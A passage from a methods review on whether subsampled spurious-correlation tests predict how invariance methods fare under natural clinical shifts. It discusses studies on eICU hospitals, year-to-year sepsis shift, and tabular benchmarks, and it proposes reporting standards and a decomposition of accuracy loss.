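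(Compton and colleagues describe the synthetic correlations of the 2021 study as flipped labels and added noise. They don't mention its subsampling, which is the design closest to their own setting.)

### Searching eICU for hospitals that really differ

The ideal check on the subsampled eICU results would be a group of hospitals where a natural shift makes mortality prediction fail. Spathis and Hyland (2022) searched for such a group in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*. For each of 127 hospitals, they trained a model on the others and compared its AUROC at the held-out hospital with its AUROC on new patients from the training hospitals. They then put the 12 largest hospitals from the worst fifth in a test set.

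Spathis and Hyland then checked whether training on patients from these 12 hospitals would help. A model trained only on other hospitals had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as a model trained only on the 12, and a model trained on all hospitals had 0.72. The model trained only on other hospitals had 17,962 training patients, while the local one had 1,525. When they cut all the training sets to about 1,525 patients, the AUROC was 0.68 for the model trained on other hospitals, 0.67 for the local one and 0.69 for the one trained on all hospitals.

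If measurements were related to death differently at these hospitals, training on their own data should have helped more. Their patients' outcomes may instead be harder for any model to predict. Chance could also explain some of the low scores, because nearly all the candidate hospitals had only 100 to 400 patients.

The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a real shift, because the confidence intervals extend about 0.08 either side of each score. The local model also scored 0.71 in one comparison and 0.67 in the other with the same number of training patients, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

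Spathis and Hyland argue that even if a method had beaten ERM on the artificial shifts of the 2021 study, it might not have worked on real ones. Their search also suggests that eICU is a poor dataset for testing this, at least for predicting deaths. They found no relationship between the ratio of men to women among a hospital's patients and how well a model performed there, so the correlation with sex created by subsampling has no obvious natural counterpart in these data. They suggest predicting length of stay instead, since it depends more on how a hospital operates.

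### Changes over time at one hospital

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found a clearer natural shift by comparing different years at the same Boston hospital. Four hours after patients entered intensive care, the models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation. The largest change was for sepsis, where models trained on data from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower on patients from 2017 to 2019 than models trained on data from those later years.

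Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the older models would miss 5 sepsis cases, compared with 4 in the period they were trained on. False alarms would rise from 25 to 32.

Training on all the data from 2008 to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049 over the oldest models. Guo and colleagues also trained models on the same years with GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL and two other methods that try to make a model's representations or predictions similar across periods. Some methods did slightly better than ERM and some slightly worse, and strengthening the penalties didn't help. Adding unlabelled patients from 2017 to 2019 made little difference.

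This agrees with the 2021 finding that invariance methods rarely beat ERM, and that training data closer to the test environment helps more. But it doesn't show that the methods failed for the same reason. The share of women in the sepsis task barely changed, from 43% to 41%, and Guo and colleagues did not investigate what caused the shift. Unlike the subsampled data, the Boston data may have contained no single correlation for the methods to discard.

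The same uncertainty affects models in use. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a widely used sepsis model that Epic, a medical-records company, developed on data from 2013 to 2015. At Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, the model performed below expectations and produced many false alerts, but this result doesn't show which probability changed.

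ERM isn't always the best method under natural clinical shifts. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites work by Hai and colleagues in which domain generalization worked well for predicting readmission of diabetic patients across hospitals. Duan and colleagues' eICU results, described earlier, also included modest gains from existing methods. We therefore shouldn't assume that the failures on subsampled data hold for every clinical task.

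### Recent comparisons on images and tabular data

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares training methods on image datasets, some with controlled shifts and some with natural ones. Among pretrained networks, CausIRL-M, a method for generalizing to new environments, scored slightly below an ordinary ResNet on the controlled shifts (80.8 against 81.5) but above it on the natural ones (65.9 against 61.6). Without pretraining, the ResNet was about 5 points ahead on both, so whether the ranking on controlled shifts held for natural ones depended on pretraining.

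*CAFE* (2026) reports a result on tabular data that carried over from synthetic shifts to natural ones. The method constructs new input variables from existing ones, and its developers first tested it on synthetic shifts that left the underlying causal mechanisms unchanged. They then tested it on US census data, where the mechanisms may also have changed, for example by training on 2014 and testing on 2018. CAFE kept 91% to 95% of its original F1 score, compared with 82% to 87% for a model using the existing variables. The developers caution that synthetic shifts miss the full complexity of natural ones. Their synthetic shifts also differ from a change in P(Y|Z), so the result supports subsampled tests only indirectly.

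### What a convincing experiment would report

A subsampling experiment should include several strengths of correlation in both training and testing, with some as mild as those in the congressional tweets and some where the correlation gets stronger. It should report the number of records in every combination of label and confounder. It also needs a model trained on an equally large sample without the correlation, because the X-ray and eICU studies both found that the amount of data affected their comparisons.

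Researchers should run the shown and hidden conditions on the same samples. They should also measure how well the remaining inputs predict Z, to check whether removing Z from the inputs hid it from the model. They should report AUROC overall and within each group, and how positives in each group rank against negatives in the other.

Experiments that induce a shift by subsampling should also test a natural shift on the same task. For tabular data, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses two existing collections of natural shifts, TableShift and WhyShift. TableShift includes hospital readmission and diabetes tasks.

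If the natural data record Z, researchers can also calculate how much of a drop in accuracy subsampling could have reproduced. Let a(y,z) be a model's accuracy for each combination of label and confounder on new data from the training environment, and a′(y,z) its accuracy in the natural test environment. The total drop is

Σ [P_train(y,z) − P_test(y,z)] × a(y,z) + Σ P_test(y,z) × [a(y,z) − a′(y,z)]

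The first sum is the effect of changing the proportions of the four combinations, which is the only part subsampling can simulate. The second is the effect of changes in P(X|Y,Z).

For example, the model given Z in the worked example is right whenever Z matches the label, which is 80% of the time in training. Suppose that at a new hospital Z matches the label only 60% of the time, and unfamiliar equipment lowers the model's accuracy on the matching records from 100% to 90%. Its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 54%. Of the 26 points lost, 20 come from the changed proportions and 6 from the equipment.

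This calculation needs enough records in all four combinations of sex and outcome. An eICU hospital with 50 patients and a typical death rate would have only five or six deaths across both sexes, so researchers would have to pool hospitals or use a more common outcome.
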